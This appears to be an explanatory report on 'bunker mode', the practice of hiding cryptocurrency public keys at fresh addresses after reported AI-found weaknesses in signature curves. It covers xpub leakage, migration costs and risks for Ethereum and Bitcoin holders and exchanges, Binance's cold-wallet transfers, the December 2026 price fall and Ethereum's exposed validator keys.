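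After a fast break, coins in bunker mode would be safe at rest, but the payment that moved them to a new type of signature would be as vulnerable as any other. Babbush and colleagues mention a possible solution called *commit-reveal*. The owner first publishes a hash of the intended payment, which reveals neither the public key nor the destination. After the network has recorded the hash, the owner publishes the payment itself, and the network accepts it only if it matches the earlier record. A thief who learns the key at this second step is too late to have recorded a hash of a competing payment. Bitcoin and Ethereum do not enforce such a rule for ordinary payments, so developers would have to add it before a fast break arrived.

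### What is known about the speed

Nobody has shown that an AI-discovered attack on Bitcoin's curve exists, or published a running time for one. According to Basis Desk, Drake asserted on 3 December that AI had found an attack and guessed that the curve's security might have fallen from 128 bits to about 85. At 85 bits, deriving a private key would take about 2^85 steps instead of 2^128. Drake acknowledged that the running time was undisclosed and called the numbers "speculative best guesses". The cryptographer Jonas Nick described the evidence that 256-bit curves are broken as "very thin".

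Even if the guess is right, the attack would be slower than the one Drake had warned of in October. A cluster of a million GPUs, each performing ten billion steps a second, would need about 120 years to complete 2^85 steps. Purpose-built chips could be much faster, and each step of an unknown method might take more or less computation than this assumes. But an 85-bit attack would not by itself let someone break a key within a week on available hardware, let alone fast enough to catch a payment in transit. It would still be a good reason to move large reserves away from exposed keys, because researchers tend to improve an attack once they know it is possible.

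In a later, more specific warning on 6 December, the Ethereum Foundation said that today's computers could attack cryptography used by privacy apps such as Tornado Cash, but that ordinary wallets and the Ethereum blockchain were safe (Abrams, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*). Tornado Cash mixes many users' deposits in a shared pool so that outsiders can't match withdrawals to deposits. A program controls the pool, so a hidden key in a depositor's own wallet doesn't protect money inside it. Leaving money in the pool is therefore dangerous, and the foundation urged users to withdraw it.

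## Can a public key be known before its address is used?

Bunker mode works only if nobody except the owner knows an address's public key before the owner signs with it. Zach Herbert, a co-founder of the hardware wallet maker Foundation, objected that this is often untrue. Many wallet apps send the company behind the app an extended public key, or xpub, which lets the company compute every public key in the customer's account, including those of addresses the customer has not used yet.

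### What an xpub is for

The first Bitcoin wallets picked each private key separately at random, so owners needed a new backup whenever the wallet used up its reserve of keys. Pieter Wuille's *BIP 32* (2012) describes the method that most Bitcoin wallets now use, in which one secret seed generates all the keys. The owner can restore them all from the recovery phrase.

An xpub is the part of this system that the owner can share. It consists of a public key K and an additional 32-byte value c. To find public key number i, software hashes K, c and i into a number t and computes

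Q = K + t × G

where G is the curve's starting point. The owner's wallet makes the matching change to the private key, which it needs for signing. Someone who has only the xpub can calculate about two billion public keys in this way, but no private keys.

Wuille's main example is a web shop. Its server has to show each customer a new payment address, but a server is a dangerous place to keep private keys. With an xpub, the server can generate the addresses without private keys, so an intruder can see the incoming payments but can't take the money. An auditor can use xpubs to check all of a firm's payments. OpenSats' *BIP 32* also lists accounting systems and wallets that several people control together as uses.

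Ordinary holders mostly encounter xpubs when they set up a hardware wallet. The device keeps the private keys offline, so the phone or computer app gets the xpub from the device to show the balance and offer new addresses. In many cases, the app forwards the xpub to the company's server, which searches the ledger for payments. An app could follow a single address without the xpub, but Bitcoin users are supposed to keep changing addresses, so those who follow this old advice most carefully may well have shared an xpub.

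An xpub normally covers one account, and a wallet can contain many. Wuille's standard creates each account with a hash that includes the private key instead of the public key, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation. One account's xpub therefore reveals nothing about another account's keys, although the same recovery phrase restores both.

### A move within the same account

Suppose Maria has 10 bitcoin at address 5 of her only account. She has spent from this address before, so its public key is on the ledger. When she set up her hardware wallet, the phone app received the account's xpub, and the app's maker kept a copy.

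Maria reads about bunker mode and asks the app for a new address. It offers number 6, and she sends all 10 bitcoin there. The ledger now shows only a hash of that address's public key. But the app's maker could have computed the public key on the day she installed the app. It probably did, because wallet software watches the next few unused addresses for incoming payments. Maria has hidden her new public key from everyone except that company, though she may believe that no outsider knows it.

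She could instead open a second account on the same device and send the coins to its first address. The company's xpub does not cover that account. But if she adds the account to the app to see her balance, the app will request the new xpub, which would expose the new account in the same way. Some wallet programs avoid this by keeping the xpub on the user's own computer and querying outside servers only about individual addresses. Maria would also have to keep the new xpub away from her tax software and her accountant.

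The objection matters less for Ethereum, where most people use one address and an app needs only that address to look up the balance. But the word "account" can be misleading, because in many Ethereum wallets "Account 2" is the next key in the same series as "Account 1". Anyone with the xpub for that series would know both public keys.

### One company or everyone

Maria's first move still gave her some protection. Anyone can copy a public key from the ledger, but to steal from address 6, a thief needs both access to the company's records and a method of breaking the key. If only a few organisations have such a method, a maker of wallet apps is unlikely to be one of them. A dishonest company would also quickly attract suspicion if only its customers were losing coins from fresh addresses.

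Bitcoin developer Andrew Poelstra (2021) wrote in *PSA*, a mailing-list thread about quantum attacks, that people do not treat xpubs as secrets and that outsiders can easily get them. Others in the thread used an estimate that 37% of all bitcoin was at risk, but Poelstra expected the real figure to be "close to 100%".

That is a sensible assumption for a network designer, who has to plan for the worst, but it goes too far as a description of what thieves would do first. An attacker who needs a week for each key and can choose from millions of bitcoin on the public ledger has little reason to start by stealing customer records. Nunchuk, which makes a wallet app, made a similar judgment in 2026, when Coldcard hardware wallets turned out to have generated weak keys. Its *Navigating an Emergency* says the coins in most immediate danger were those at addresses that had already been spent from,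 because their public keys were on the ledger. The fault did not involve breaking signatures, but the incident shows why attackers would target publicly visible keys first. Keys that only a company knows would become more attractive once the easy targets had been emptied.

A leak at the company would remove most of Maria's advantage. In the 2021 thread, another developer told Matt Corallo that the first attacks might take months per key, and that owners of hashed keys would then be safe even while spending. They would be safe only if the attacker first saw the key when they spent. A thief with a stolen xpub can start work before the owner spends, and the owner gets no warning.

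The thief could also use the xpubs to choose victims. An xpub yields addresses as well as public keys, so the thief could look up the balances and begin with the richest customers. All customers whose xpubs were in the stolen records would lose their protection at once, and nothing on the ledger would show it. They could not cancel an xpub, and deleting the app would not get it back. It would keep revealing the public keys of their unused addresses until they moved to a new account.

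Wuille warned in 2012 that extended keys need more care than single ones, because each corresponds to a whole set of keys. But as long as nobody can break the signatures, a leaked public key harms only its owner's privacy, so companies have had no strong reason to guard xpubs as carefully as money. Since crypto companies have lost customer data before, a large holder should assume that a shared xpub may leak. Herbert's objection is therefore a good reason to move coins to a new account that nobody else has seen, rather than just to a new address, but not a reason to leave them under a key that everyone can read.

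### Keys that escape without a payment

An owner can also reveal a public key by signing something other than a payment. Users log in to many Ethereum apps by signing a short message, and some exchanges ask customers to sign one to prove they own an address. Whoever receives the signature can calculate the public key from it, as Ethereum's computers do with payments, even though the address still looks unused on the ledger.

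The same key may also protect coins on more than one network. An Ethereum address works on BNB Chain, Polygon and many other networks that copied Ethereum's design, and a payment on any of them reveals the public key for all of them. When Bitcoin Cash split from Bitcoin in 2017, everyone who held bitcoin received the same amount of the new currency under the same keys. People who sold the new coins without moving their bitcoin exposed the public keys for that bitcoin. Unlike exposure through a shared xpub, this exposure is public, although an attacker has to look at a second ledger to find it.

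For bunker mode, then, an address is fresh only if its key has never signed anything on any network.

### Addresses that show the key from the start

Like Taproot and Bitcoin's earliest outputs, the ordinary addresses of some other networks have no hash to hide behind.

| Address | What the ledger shows before the first signature | Suitable for bunker mode? |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin, starting with 1, 3 or bc1q | A hash of the key or of the spending conditions | Yes |
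| Bitcoin, starting with bc1p (Taproot) | A public key | No |
| Bitcoin's earliest outputs | The public key | No |
| Ethereum, BNB Chain, Tron | A hash of the key | Yes |
| Cardano, XRP Ledger | A hash of the key | Yes |
| Solana, Stellar | The public key | No |

An ordinary Solana address is the owner's public key in a different notation. Solana users can open as many new addresses as they like, but each one reveals its key to anyone who sees it, so they cannot follow Drake's advice. Solana and Stellar sign with EdDSA on a different curve from Bitcoin's, so a method that broke Bitcoin's signatures would not necessarily work on theirs, although EdDSA is also on the NSA's list. If a method did break signatures on that curve, holders on these networks could not hide their public keys by moving to new addresses while they waited for new signature schemes.

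The design of Taproot, an address format that came into use in 2021, shows that even Bitcoin's developers did not think hiding keys was worth much. They left the key visible because this saves space and makes some new features easier to build. In *PSA*, Luke Dashjr (2021) warned other developers that the exposed share of bitcoin could only grow without the hash, whereas it could shrink if hashed addresses remained the standard and people learned not to reuse them. Corallo answered that developers had been telling people not to reuse addresses for at least nine years without solving the problem, and that many old coins would stay exposed anyway.

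Corallo was right about people's habits, since nearly all of the rise in exposed bitcoin since early 2021 must have come from address reuse. The exposed total was roughly 1.6 million bitcoin higher by October 2026. According to Stone, 1.94 million bitcoin were exposed that month because of their format, and about 1.71 million of these were in very old outputs, which leaves at most 230,000 in Taproot. BIP-360, a draft proposal, would offer most of Taproot's features without the visible key, but Bitcoin has not adopted it.

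### Which exposed coins a move would help

In May 2026, Glassnode's *Measuring Bitcoin's Quantum-Exposed Supply* counted a coin as exposed if its public key was visible on the blockchain. It separated coins whose format shows the key from coins whose owners revealed it by spending. The table compares that count with two later ones. The November split is calculated from percentages in *Bitcoin Quantum Risk* (Jones, 2026).

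| Count | All exposed bitcoin | Share of supply | Exposed by reuse | Exposed by format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 6.04 million | 30.2% | 4.12 million | 1.92 million |
| October 2026 | 6.26 million | About 31% | 4.33 million | 1.94 million |
| 10 November 2026 | 7.12 million | 35.4% | About 5.2 million | About 1.9 million |

A month after Drake's post, the exposed total had risen. The amount exposed by address format had hardly changed, so the increase came from reuse. In November, exchanges held nearly half of the coins exposed by reuse. A few large holders can cause such a jump. For example, if an exchange makes one payment from an address that holds 50,000 bitcoin and leaves the rest there, it exposes all the remaining coins. The total can also fall quickly. In early December, Binance moved coins to fresh addresses, eight of which held about 340,000 bitcoin, or 1.7% of the supply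 (Rivas, 2026, *Binance Moves $15.8 Billion in Bitcoin. How Real Is the Quantum Threat?*).

Coins exposed by address reuse are the easiest to protect. "Moving those coins to a fresh address ends this exposure," Glassnode wrote in November. This is correct for exposure on the ledger, which is all that Glassnode measures. Some of the other 65% of bitcoin may also have public keys that others know, since owners can reveal them by sharing xpubs or signed messages, which Glassnode's count cannot include.

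Owners of coins in an exposed format, such as Taproot, can also protect them at any time by moving them to a hashed address. Bitcoin's earliest coins are harder to protect because many of their owners have died, lost their private keys or stopped paying attention, and nobody else can sign for them. *The Quantum Threat to Bitcoin*, a report by the Human Rights Foundation, estimates that 1.72 million bitcoin in very early address types may be dormant or lost. A few early owners are evidently still active, but the 200 bitcoin that left wallets from Bitcoin's first year on 3 December are only about 0.012% of that total.

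## What would bunker mode cost users and exchanges?

The network fee for moving coins to a fresh address is usually small. On 6 December 2026, Binance sent almost exactly 38,000 bitcoin, worth about $1.8 billion, from an old wallet to a new address. According to Rivas, the fee was 2,350 satoshis (hundred-millionths of a bitcoin), or about $1.09. The larger burdens of bunker mode are the work, the services an owner has to give up, and the risk of an irreversible mistake. Someone with a modern Bitcoin wallet may hardly notice these burdens, but they are substantial for active Ethereum users and for exchanges that sign payments all day.

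### One payment from an Ethereum account

Suppose Lena has an ordinary Ethereum account with 10 ether, 5,000 USDC (a token that its issuer redeems for one dollar) and 200 units of a second token. She has also deposited 6 ether with a lending app, which is a program on the blockchain, and borrowed 4,000 USDC against it. If the value of her 6 ether falls too close to what she owes, other users can repay part of her debt and take some of the ether at a discount.

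Lena pays a friend 1 ether. Her signature reveals the account's public key, so under Drake's rule she has to move everything the key controls to a new account. She can move the remaining 9 ether in one transfer, but each kind of token needs its own transfer because a separate program records who owns it.

The loan is harder to move because the lending app records both the deposit and the debt under Lena's old address, and the large lending apps generally don't let a borrower transfer a debt to another address. She has to repay the 4,000 USDC before she can withdraw all 6 of her ether. She has enough USDC in the account, but if she had spent the borrowed money, she would have to sell ether or find the dollars elsewhere.

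The table lists the steps in a workable order. Ethereum charges for computation in units called gas. On 3 December, Basis Desk showed a price of 2.5 gwei (billionths of an ether) per unit, with ether at about $1,576. The gas amounts are rough, typical values and vary between apps.

| Step | Gas | Fee at 2.5 gwei |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the friend 1 ether | 21,000 | $0.08 |
| Permit the lending app to collect USDC | 50,000 | $0.20 |
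| Repay the loan | 200,000 | $0.79 |
| Withdraw the 6 ether | 250,000 | $0.99 |
| Move the remaining USDC | 60,000 | $0.24 |
| Move the second token | 60,000 | $0.24 |
| Move all the ether | 21,000 | $0.08 |
| Total | 662,000 | About $2.60 |

Without bunker mode, Lena would have stopped after the first row. The other six cost her about $2.50, which is little for someone with more than $20,000 in the account. Those were the fees on a day when the crypto market was close to panic, but fees can rise steeply when many people compete for space in the same blocks. At 100 gwei, a level that Ethereum often exceeded in 2021, the same seven steps would cost about $104. A mass migration could bring such fees back, since every payment would lead to at least one more transaction.

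Lena would do best to move her ether last, because she needs it in the old account to pay the fees for the other steps. Drake's advice to sweep the remainder at once might lead her to move it straight after the payment, since that is the easiest step, and she would then have to send some back. A wallet that can bundle several steps into one transaction would spare her this, provided that its developers had written and tested a bundle for her lending app.

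Lena ends up with about 15 ether, 1,000 USDC and her second token in the new account, but no loan. Some lending apps let one account make a deposit on behalf of another, so she could put the 6 ether back to earn interest. But borrowing against it, trading or voting would require a signature from the new account, which would expose its key. An ordinary account that has to stay fresh can do little more than receive and hold assets.

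People who use Ethereum for long-term savings can tolerate this, but those who use its financial apps would have to give up most of that use or accept that their keys are visible.

Owners can't move some assets quickly, even if they are willing to pay. Lena can withdraw her 6 ether only if the lending app has at least that much not out on loan, and in a panic many depositors may want theirs at the same time. Staked ether, which owners lock up to help run the network in return for interest, has to go through an exit queue that can last for days or weeks. The network then pays it out to an address that the owner chose earlier and can't change. If the key for that address is already exposed, the ether still has to arrive there before the owner can move it somewhere safe. Tokens that an employer releases in instalments may also keep arriving at the old address for years.

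A different type of account would avoid much of this. A *smart account* is a program that holds the assets and determines whose signature is valid. Its owner can make a payment and install a new signing key in the same transaction, without changing the address or moving the tokens and the loan. Lena would have to go through the full move once to switch to a smart account, and she would then depend on the program being free of errors. The temporary arrangement that Ethereum has offered for ordinary accounts since 2025 doesn't let owners replace the key in this way, because the original private key keeps full control of the account.

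### The same payment from a Bitcoin wallet

Some bitcoin wallets issue a new address for every payment received and send the change from each outgoing payment to another new address. In bunker mode, users of these wallets would sign once per payment, as they already do. Their existing recovery phrase also covers the new addresses, so they wouldn't need another backup.

His extra costs are tiny. If he has received several payments at one address, he has to spend them all together, which makes the transaction larger. On 3 December Basis Desk showed a Bitcoin fee of 6 satoshis per unit of transaction size, with bitcoin at about $56,100. At those prices a simple payment cost about 47 cents, and each additional received payment being spent added about 23 cents. If he has reused addresses, he needs one more transaction to move the coins held at them, and if he has shared his xpub, he should open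 a new account first.

The Bitcoin users who mocked Drake for renaming old advice were therefore judging the plan from a network where it costs almost nothing. The complaints that bunker mode is trivial and that it is ruinously expensive can't both apply to the same people.

### Mistakes and Buterin's losses

On both networks, moving money carries risks that leaving it alone does not. An owner may copy the wrong address, send a token over a network that the recipient doesn't support, or leave behind a token that the wallet app doesn't display. In the worst case, the owner writes down a new wallet's recovery phrase incorrectly and discovers the mistake only when the phone breaks, perhaps a year later, and the phrase can't restore the wallet.

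Careful people usually guard against this by sending a small amount to the new wallet and then sending some of it back. Sending it back defeats bunker mode, because it requires a signature from the new address. The owner can instead erase the new wallet, restore it from the recovery phrase and check that the same address appears, which requires no signature. But few users know this, and someone who erases the wrong device may cause the loss that the test was meant to prevent.

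Buterin described this kind of risk in October, when he said he had lost more to botched migrations than to all hacks combined. This is one person's experience, and none of those hacks involved broken signatures, so we can't use it to estimate the losses from a real break. It is still a useful warning, because Buterin understands Ethereum's accounts far better than the average holder. Most people have simpler holdings than he does, but they have less practice and nobody to ask.

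Changpeng Zhao, the co-founder of Binance, raised a similar concern in March, before Drake's proposal. *CZ Says Crypto Must Upgrade to Post-Quantum Algorithms* (Bartek, 2026) reports that he listed manual wallet migration by people who hold their own keys among the risks of moving to new signature schemes. He was talking about the eventual upgrade, which holders will have to make whether or not they use bunker mode first, so bunker mode adds extra moves for them.

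Drake had also warned against haste, but starting slowly makes only the first move safer. The rule requires another move after every payment while bunker mode lasts.

That could be a long time. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Flags AI Risk to Bitcoin, Ethereum Security* (2026) gives mid-2028 as the target for Ethereum's upgrades against quantum and AI attacks, about 18 months after the December warnings. Suppose that a holder makes one payment a month until then and moves the rest of the money each time. If every move has a chance p of losing everything, the chance of at least one such loss in 18 moves is

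1 − (1 − p)^18

This comes to 8.6% if p is 0.5%, and 1.8% if p is 0.1%. Nobody has measured the true rate, which must differ greatly between a careful engineer and a nervous beginner. Whatever the rate, the routine is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of theft by more than it raises the risk of an accident.

That is hard to believe in the case of small holders, because a slow attacker would start with the richest accounts. If Basis Desk is right that in December Drake excused individuals with less than $10 million, the exemption was sensible.

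A wealthier holder can reduce the number of moves by keeping savings at a fresh address and a small amount for everyday use in an ordinary account whose public key is visible. If the owner refills the spending account every six months, the savings move three times in 18 months instead of 18 times. Assuming a 0.5% chance of an accident per move, the total risk falls from 8.6% to 1.5%. This breaks Drake's rule for the spending money but protects nearly all of the wealth.

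### Why exchanges expose so many keys

Of all holders, Drake most wanted exchanges to move their coins. Glassnode found that exchanges held nearly 1.8 million bitcoin under exposed keys, 57% of their total. Its November count implies a higher figure, around 2.5 million from address reuse alone.

Part of the reason is how customers make deposits. An exchange typically assigns each customer a deposit address and forwards the deposits to its main wallets. The first transfer out of that address reveals its public key. The customer has saved the address or given it to an employer, so the next deposit goes to an address whose public key is already exposed. The exchange can display a new address for every deposit, but it can't simply drop the old ones, because customers would keep sending money to them and expect it to be credited.

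Deposit addresses constantly violate Drake's rule, but this matters little if cracking a key takes a week. Exchanges usually forward deposits within hours, so a thief would probably find the address empty by then.

Hot wallets, which exchanges keep online to pay withdrawals, are a bigger problem because they sign transactions all day. If an exchange sent 10,000 withdrawals a day from one Ethereum account, it would send one every 8.6 seconds. Ethereum has a block slot only every 12 seconds, so a strict reading of the rule would require the exchange to abandon its account more than once per block. If the account also held 100 different tokens, moving them to each new account would take a million extra transfers a day, about as many transactions as the whole Ethereum network handled on a typical day in 2023.

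So no large exchange could follow the rule strictly with wallets of this type, but it wouldn't need to if Drake's estimate of a week to crack each key is about right. If the exchange replaced its hot wallet every day, a thief would have one day to crack each key, and the exchange would make 100 transfers a day instead of a million to move the 100 tokens. On Bitcoin, the exchange can do better because a single transaction can pay hundreds of customers and send the change to a new address.

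Even changing addresses daily causes problems beyond the fees. Other exchanges, trading firms and compliance departments recognise a hot wallet by its address, and some accept payments only from addresses on an approved list, which someone would have to update every day. A payment from an unknown address can also look like theft to firms that monitor the blockchain for stolen money.

Exchanges also deal with far more than two networks. In mid-November, as Binance was restoring withdrawals after an interruption, Thompson (2026) reported in *Binance Reopens Withdrawals on 87 Networks, Targets Full Recovery* that Binance had reopened them on 87 networks, hoped to finish by the end of the following week, and warned of further delays for some assets. The interruption had nothing to do with hiding keys, but an exchange that wanted to hide them would need a separate procedure for many of these networks,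 and on some, such as Solana, hiding the key is impossible.

A company that issues a stablecoin, such as Tether, would have to replace some keys in the token's own program as well as move its coins. These keys authorise the creation of new tokens, and a thief with enough of them could create tokens without touching any existing balance.

Cold storage fits bunker mode much better. An exchange keeps most of its customers' money in wallets whose keys stay offline and may not sign anything for weeks. Several employees usually have to approve each transaction, and on Bitcoin the same approval can cover sending the remainder to a new address. The extra work is creating and backing up the new keys and checking the address.

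Under Drake's rule, each withdrawal puts an address's whole balance at risk. Rivas reports that one old Binance address once held nearly 248,598 bitcoin, about $11.5 billion at the 6 December price. To withdraw 500 bitcoin, Binance would have had to move the other 248,098 as well, and a wrong change address could have lost all of them. The sensible precaution is to divide the reserve among many addresses, so that each withdrawal moves only a small part of it.

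Many exchanges publish a proof of reserves to show that they still have the money, and they must also do this without exposing the public keys of their new addresses. Signing a message to prove control of a new address would expose its key. A transfer from a publicly known wallet to a destination announced in advance is better evidence, since only the old wallet has to sign.

### How custodians responded

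Basis Desk's account of Drake's December call is AI-generated, so it warrants some caution, but the headline of the Unchained article it cites supports the main point, that Drake told Binance to migrate quickly. Drake reportedly gave custodians in general 8 to 12 weeks, which would end between late January and late February 2027.

Binance moved much faster than that. It announced on 5 December that it was transferring cold-wallet holdings to addresses whose public keys had never appeared on the blockchain, and it published ten destination addresses the next day. By 7 December it had spread the roughly 340,000 bitcoin over eight of them, in amounts from 23,017 to 66,000. Galaxy Research, a crypto investment firm's research arm, identified a source wallet with an exposed key, according to EconoTimes' *Galaxy Research Says Binance Moved 340,525.76 Bitcoin (BTC) to SegWit Addresses* (2026). The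 large old address that Rivas examined had only about 0.04 bitcoin left.

If all of the transferred coins had been under exposed keys, one company reduced the exposed bitcoin at exchanges by about a fifth of Glassnode's lower figure within a few days, and this probably cost a few dollars in network fees. The objection that bunker mode costs too much is weakest for these large, rarely used reserves, which a slow attacker would also want most.

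EconoTimes' *Binance Moves Cold-Wallet Holdings in Post-Quantum Security Upgrade* (2026) reports that Binance had seen no public evidence that quantum computers can break the signatures of major networks. Its chief executive considers the fear of a quantum attack exaggerated, according to the German article *340,525 Bitcoin bewegt* (2026). A company can consistently think an attack is unlikely and still spend a weekend protecting $15.8 billion against it.

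The timing suggests that Drake's appeal may have influenced Binance, but the exchange had other reasons to act. The NSA had issued its warning three days earlier, the price of bitcoin had fallen sharply, and customers were anxious. Binance told them that the transfers were internal and that they didn't need to do anything. It also promised to update its proof of reserves and committed at least $10 million to outside work on post-quantum security, including shared migration tools. A third party will audit the programme every year.

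In these reports, Binance does not commit to the second half of Drake's rule. To follow it, the exchange will have to move the rest of the 66,000 bitcoin in its largest new address to another new address after the first withdrawal, and give up its habit of using one well-known address for years. This change will burden the exchange more than the transfers in December did.

Brian Armstrong, Coinbase's chief executive, published a memo on 3 December that declared an internal "Code Red" to speed up the company's post-quantum work. Roberts (2026), in *Coinbase CEO declares Code Red*, writes that Armstrong pointed to years of preparation but thought further discoveries might shorten the time available. Two months earlier Lindell, the company's head of cryptography, had called Drake's warning fear-mongering. The memo shows that Coinbase now treats the work as urgent, but it doesn't reverse Lindell's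 judgment, since a faster move to new signatures makes sense with or without bunker mode.

Fireblocks, which provides custody technology to financial firms, is trying to make the routine unnecessary. Its Post-Quantum Bitcoin is an open-source format for locking up coins so that they resist quantum attacks, and it requires no change to Bitcoin's rules, according to *What the NSA's New Encryption Warning Means for Bitcoin Holders* (Daodu, 2026). Drake also expects wallets and smart accounts to gain ready-to-use hash-based signatures within months, according to Basis Desk. The burden of bunker mode depends heavily on whether such tools arrive on time. If they were ready in six months instead of 18, the holder who pays someone once a month would have to move six times. With a 0.5% chance of accidental loss per move, the chance of losing everything by accident would fall from 8.6% to about 3%.

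## What would hidden coins be worth if signatures broke?

Even if a holder follows bunker mode perfectly, the value of their coins still depends on what other people will pay for them. Several critics therefore argued that hiding public keys might protect the coins without preserving their value.

Qureshi argued that if thieves emptied the exposed addresses and sold what they took, the price would collapse, and coins at fresh addresses would become worthless along with the rest. Eli Ben-Sasson, chief executive of StarkWare, which builds cryptographic systems for Ethereum, argued that other parts of Ethereum would fail too and that fees would rise sharply. Lindell pointed to damage outside crypto, as did Taylor Monahan, a security researcher who founded the wallet company MyCrypto and later worked on the MetaMask wallet. Banking, websites and software updates also rely on digital signatures.

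All of this assumes that signatures break. The damage would then depend largely on how long a thief needs to recover one key and how much that key protects.

### How much thieves could sell

At Drake's speed, a thief with one cluster could break only about 52 keys a year, and so would start with the most valuable. Drake thought attackers might target Satoshi's coins first, but these are less attractive than their total suggests. Researchers usually attribute about 1.1 million bitcoin to Satoshi, nearly all of it in amounts of 50, each under its own key. Breaking one of these keys would take a week and yield about $2.4 million at a price of $48,000 per bitcoin. An exchange wallet with 50,000 bitcoin under one exposed key would yield a thousand times as much for the same work.

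The exchange, however, can react by moving its coins. Binance moved about 340,000 bitcoin in a few days in December. Once large holders recognised the first thefts and moved their reserves, thieves would be left mainly with abandoned coins.

The table illustrates how quickly one cluster could take those coins, assuming 1.7 million old bitcoin in 34,000 separate amounts of 50. The figures are calculated from that assumption and are not a forecast.

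| Time to break one key | Bitcoin taken in a year | Time to take all 1.7 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 2,600 | About 650 years |
| 1 day | 18,250 | 93 years |
| 1 hour | 438,000 | 4 years |
| 1 minute | All 1.7 million | 24 days |

Miners currently receive about 164,000 new bitcoin a year, and the market absorbs them. One cluster that needed a week per key would add less than 2% to that supply. A hundred clusters would add 260,000 bitcoin a year, more than the miners produce, but would still take more than six years to empty the old addresses. Developers would have some of that time to introduce new signatures. With a cheap method that took a minute per key, thieves could sell all the old coins within a month, plus anything that exchanges and other holders had not yet moved. Qureshi's prediction is believable in that case.

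Even a slow break might give holders less warning than these figures suggest, because a theft would leave an ordinary, valid signature on the ledger. When 200 bitcoin left wallets from Bitcoin's first year on 3 December, nobody could tell from the ledger alone whether the owners had signed. An exchange that lost one wallet would probably suspect an employee or a hacked computer first. Holders who waited for proof of a break could also face delays, because Bitcoin usually handles fewer than 700,000 payments a day. If 20 million people tried to move their coins at once, they would need about a month.

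A thief who alone could break signatures would have a reason to sell slowly, since a crash would also reduce the value of the stolen coins. That restraint would disappear if several groups could do so, because each would want to sell before the others. A government that wanted to damage the network, or a thief who had bet on a falling price, might prefer a crash.

Qureshi also assumes that exposed coins stay where they are, but owners can still move most of them. If the largest holders moved theirs first, as Drake proposed, thieves would have less to sell and the hidden coins would lose less value.

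### The price fall in December

The price can also collapse without any theft. Bitcoin lost almost a third of its value in the first days of December, although James Butterfill, head of research at the investment firm CoinShares, noted that nobody had demonstrated an attack that compromised it.

Bitcoin closed near $59,600 on Tuesday 1 December, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The US agencies published their warning the next day. The price fell to $50,926 on Thursday and to $40,906.74 on Saturday, its lowest level since January 2024, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026). Saturday's low was 31% below Tuesday's close.

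Ten bitcoin would have fallen in value from $596,000 to about $409,000, whether or not the public key was hidden. Buyers pay no extra for coins from a fresh address, because the coins move to the buyer's own address.

Fear about cryptography was clearly one cause. Butterfill attributed Thursday's selling to it "in significant part", according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026). The currencies that rose are better evidence. BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin slides towards US$50,000 as AI threat to encryption sends investors into* (2026) reports that traders bought tokens they regarded as safe from quantum computers. In 24 hours NEAR gained nearly 10%, Zcash around 30% and the much smaller Quantus nearly 40%. If investors had only been fleeing risky assets, these should have fallen too. Zcash's buyers were paying for promised protection, since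 its post-quantum products were still in development.

The fall had other causes too. The Korea Times' *Bitcoin falls below $50,000 for first time since 2024* (2026) names an expected rise in US Federal Reserve interest rates, which makes traditional investments more attractive, and trouble among AI stocks. International Business Times' *Bitcoin Plunged as AI Threat Sparked Crypto Sell-Off* (2026) adds weak demand for exchange-traded funds that hold crypto. Bitcoin had also been falling for weeks. Inquisitr puts Saturday's low at about half the 4 November price, which implies that bitcoin traded at roughly $82,000 on that date. It had therefore lost more than a quarter of its value before the agencies said anything.

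Borrowed money made the fall steeper. Many traders bet on bitcoin with loans, and when their losses approach the amount they have put up, the exchange automatically closes their positions. This pushes the price down further and triggers more forced sales. 凤凰网's *AI加密安全担忧冲击币圈* (2026), a Chinese account of a CoinDesk report, cites more than $4.48 billion in forced closures within 24 hours, $3.66 billion of it from bets on a rising price. Crypto With Block's *Bitcoin Falls Below $42,000* (2026) reports about $8.3 billion of net selling in futures (contracts on the price) since Thursday morning, compared with $349 million in trading of the coins themselves. Much of the fall seems to have come from futures traders rather than long-term owners selling their coins.

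A rumour may have added to the fall in bitcoin's price. On Friday the investor Martin Shkreli wrote that OpenAI had proved that ordinary computers can efficiently solve anything a quantum computer can, which would include breaking Bitcoin's signatures. Two senior OpenAI researchers denied the claim that evening, but the price kept falling. After Anthropic and OpenAI published their joint statement on Saturday, bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 within three minutes, according to The Rupture Brief, and lost the gain by mid-afternoon. It was above $48,000 on Monday, still about a fifth below the previous Tuesday's close.

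These few days support part of Qureshi's objection. The price fell without any thief selling coins, and bunker mode could not protect holders from that loss. But the price did not go to zero, and buyers returned within days. A confirmed theft would probably have a larger effect than a vague warning, though the December figures can't show how much larger.

*Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Gautam Chhugani, an analyst at the brokerage Bernstein, who compared bitcoin's price to a prediction market on whether researchers will deliver post-quantum signatures before quantum computers arrive. If that comparison is right, hidden coins would keep much of their value after a break as long as buyers expected a repair. Geoff Kendrick of the bank Standard Chartered was less confident, because Bitcoin has no central authority to coordinate a repair and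 its last upgrade took three years. The bank halved its bitcoin price forecast for 2027 to $100,000, still more than twice the price at the weekend.

### The parts of Ethereum that cannot hide

Ben-Sasson's objection applies more to Ethereum than to Bitcoin. Bitcoin's miners add blocks by computing hashes, so breaking signatures would not by itself let a thief rewrite the ledger. Ethereum relies on validators, who lock up ether and vote on new blocks. They sign their votes with a scheme called BLS, and their public keys must be visible so others can count the votes.

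Someone who held the keys to more than a third of the locked ether could stop the network from finalising new blocks. With two thirds, the attacker could finalise a version of the ledger that left out other people's payments. Neither share would let the attacker spend coins from a hidden address, because the network's computers would still reject a payment without a valid signature from that address. But the hidden coins would be worth less if their owner couldn't reliably send them.

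This kind of attack would take a very long time if each key could only be recovered slowly. Suppose validators have locked up 36 million ether and each key controls 2,048 ether, the maximum. Controlling a third of the total would require about 5,900 keys, which one cluster would need more than 110 years to recover at a week each. It would take longer if many keys controlled less than the maximum.

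The other component Ben-Sasson named, KZG, has no such protection. A KZG commitment is a short summary of a large batch of data, and it lets a computer check small samples instead of downloading the whole batch. Ethereum uses it for data from *rollups*, cheaper networks that process payments in bulk and record the results on Ethereum. The scheme depends on a secret number created in a one-time ceremony. That number stays unknown as long as at least one participant destroyed their share of it.

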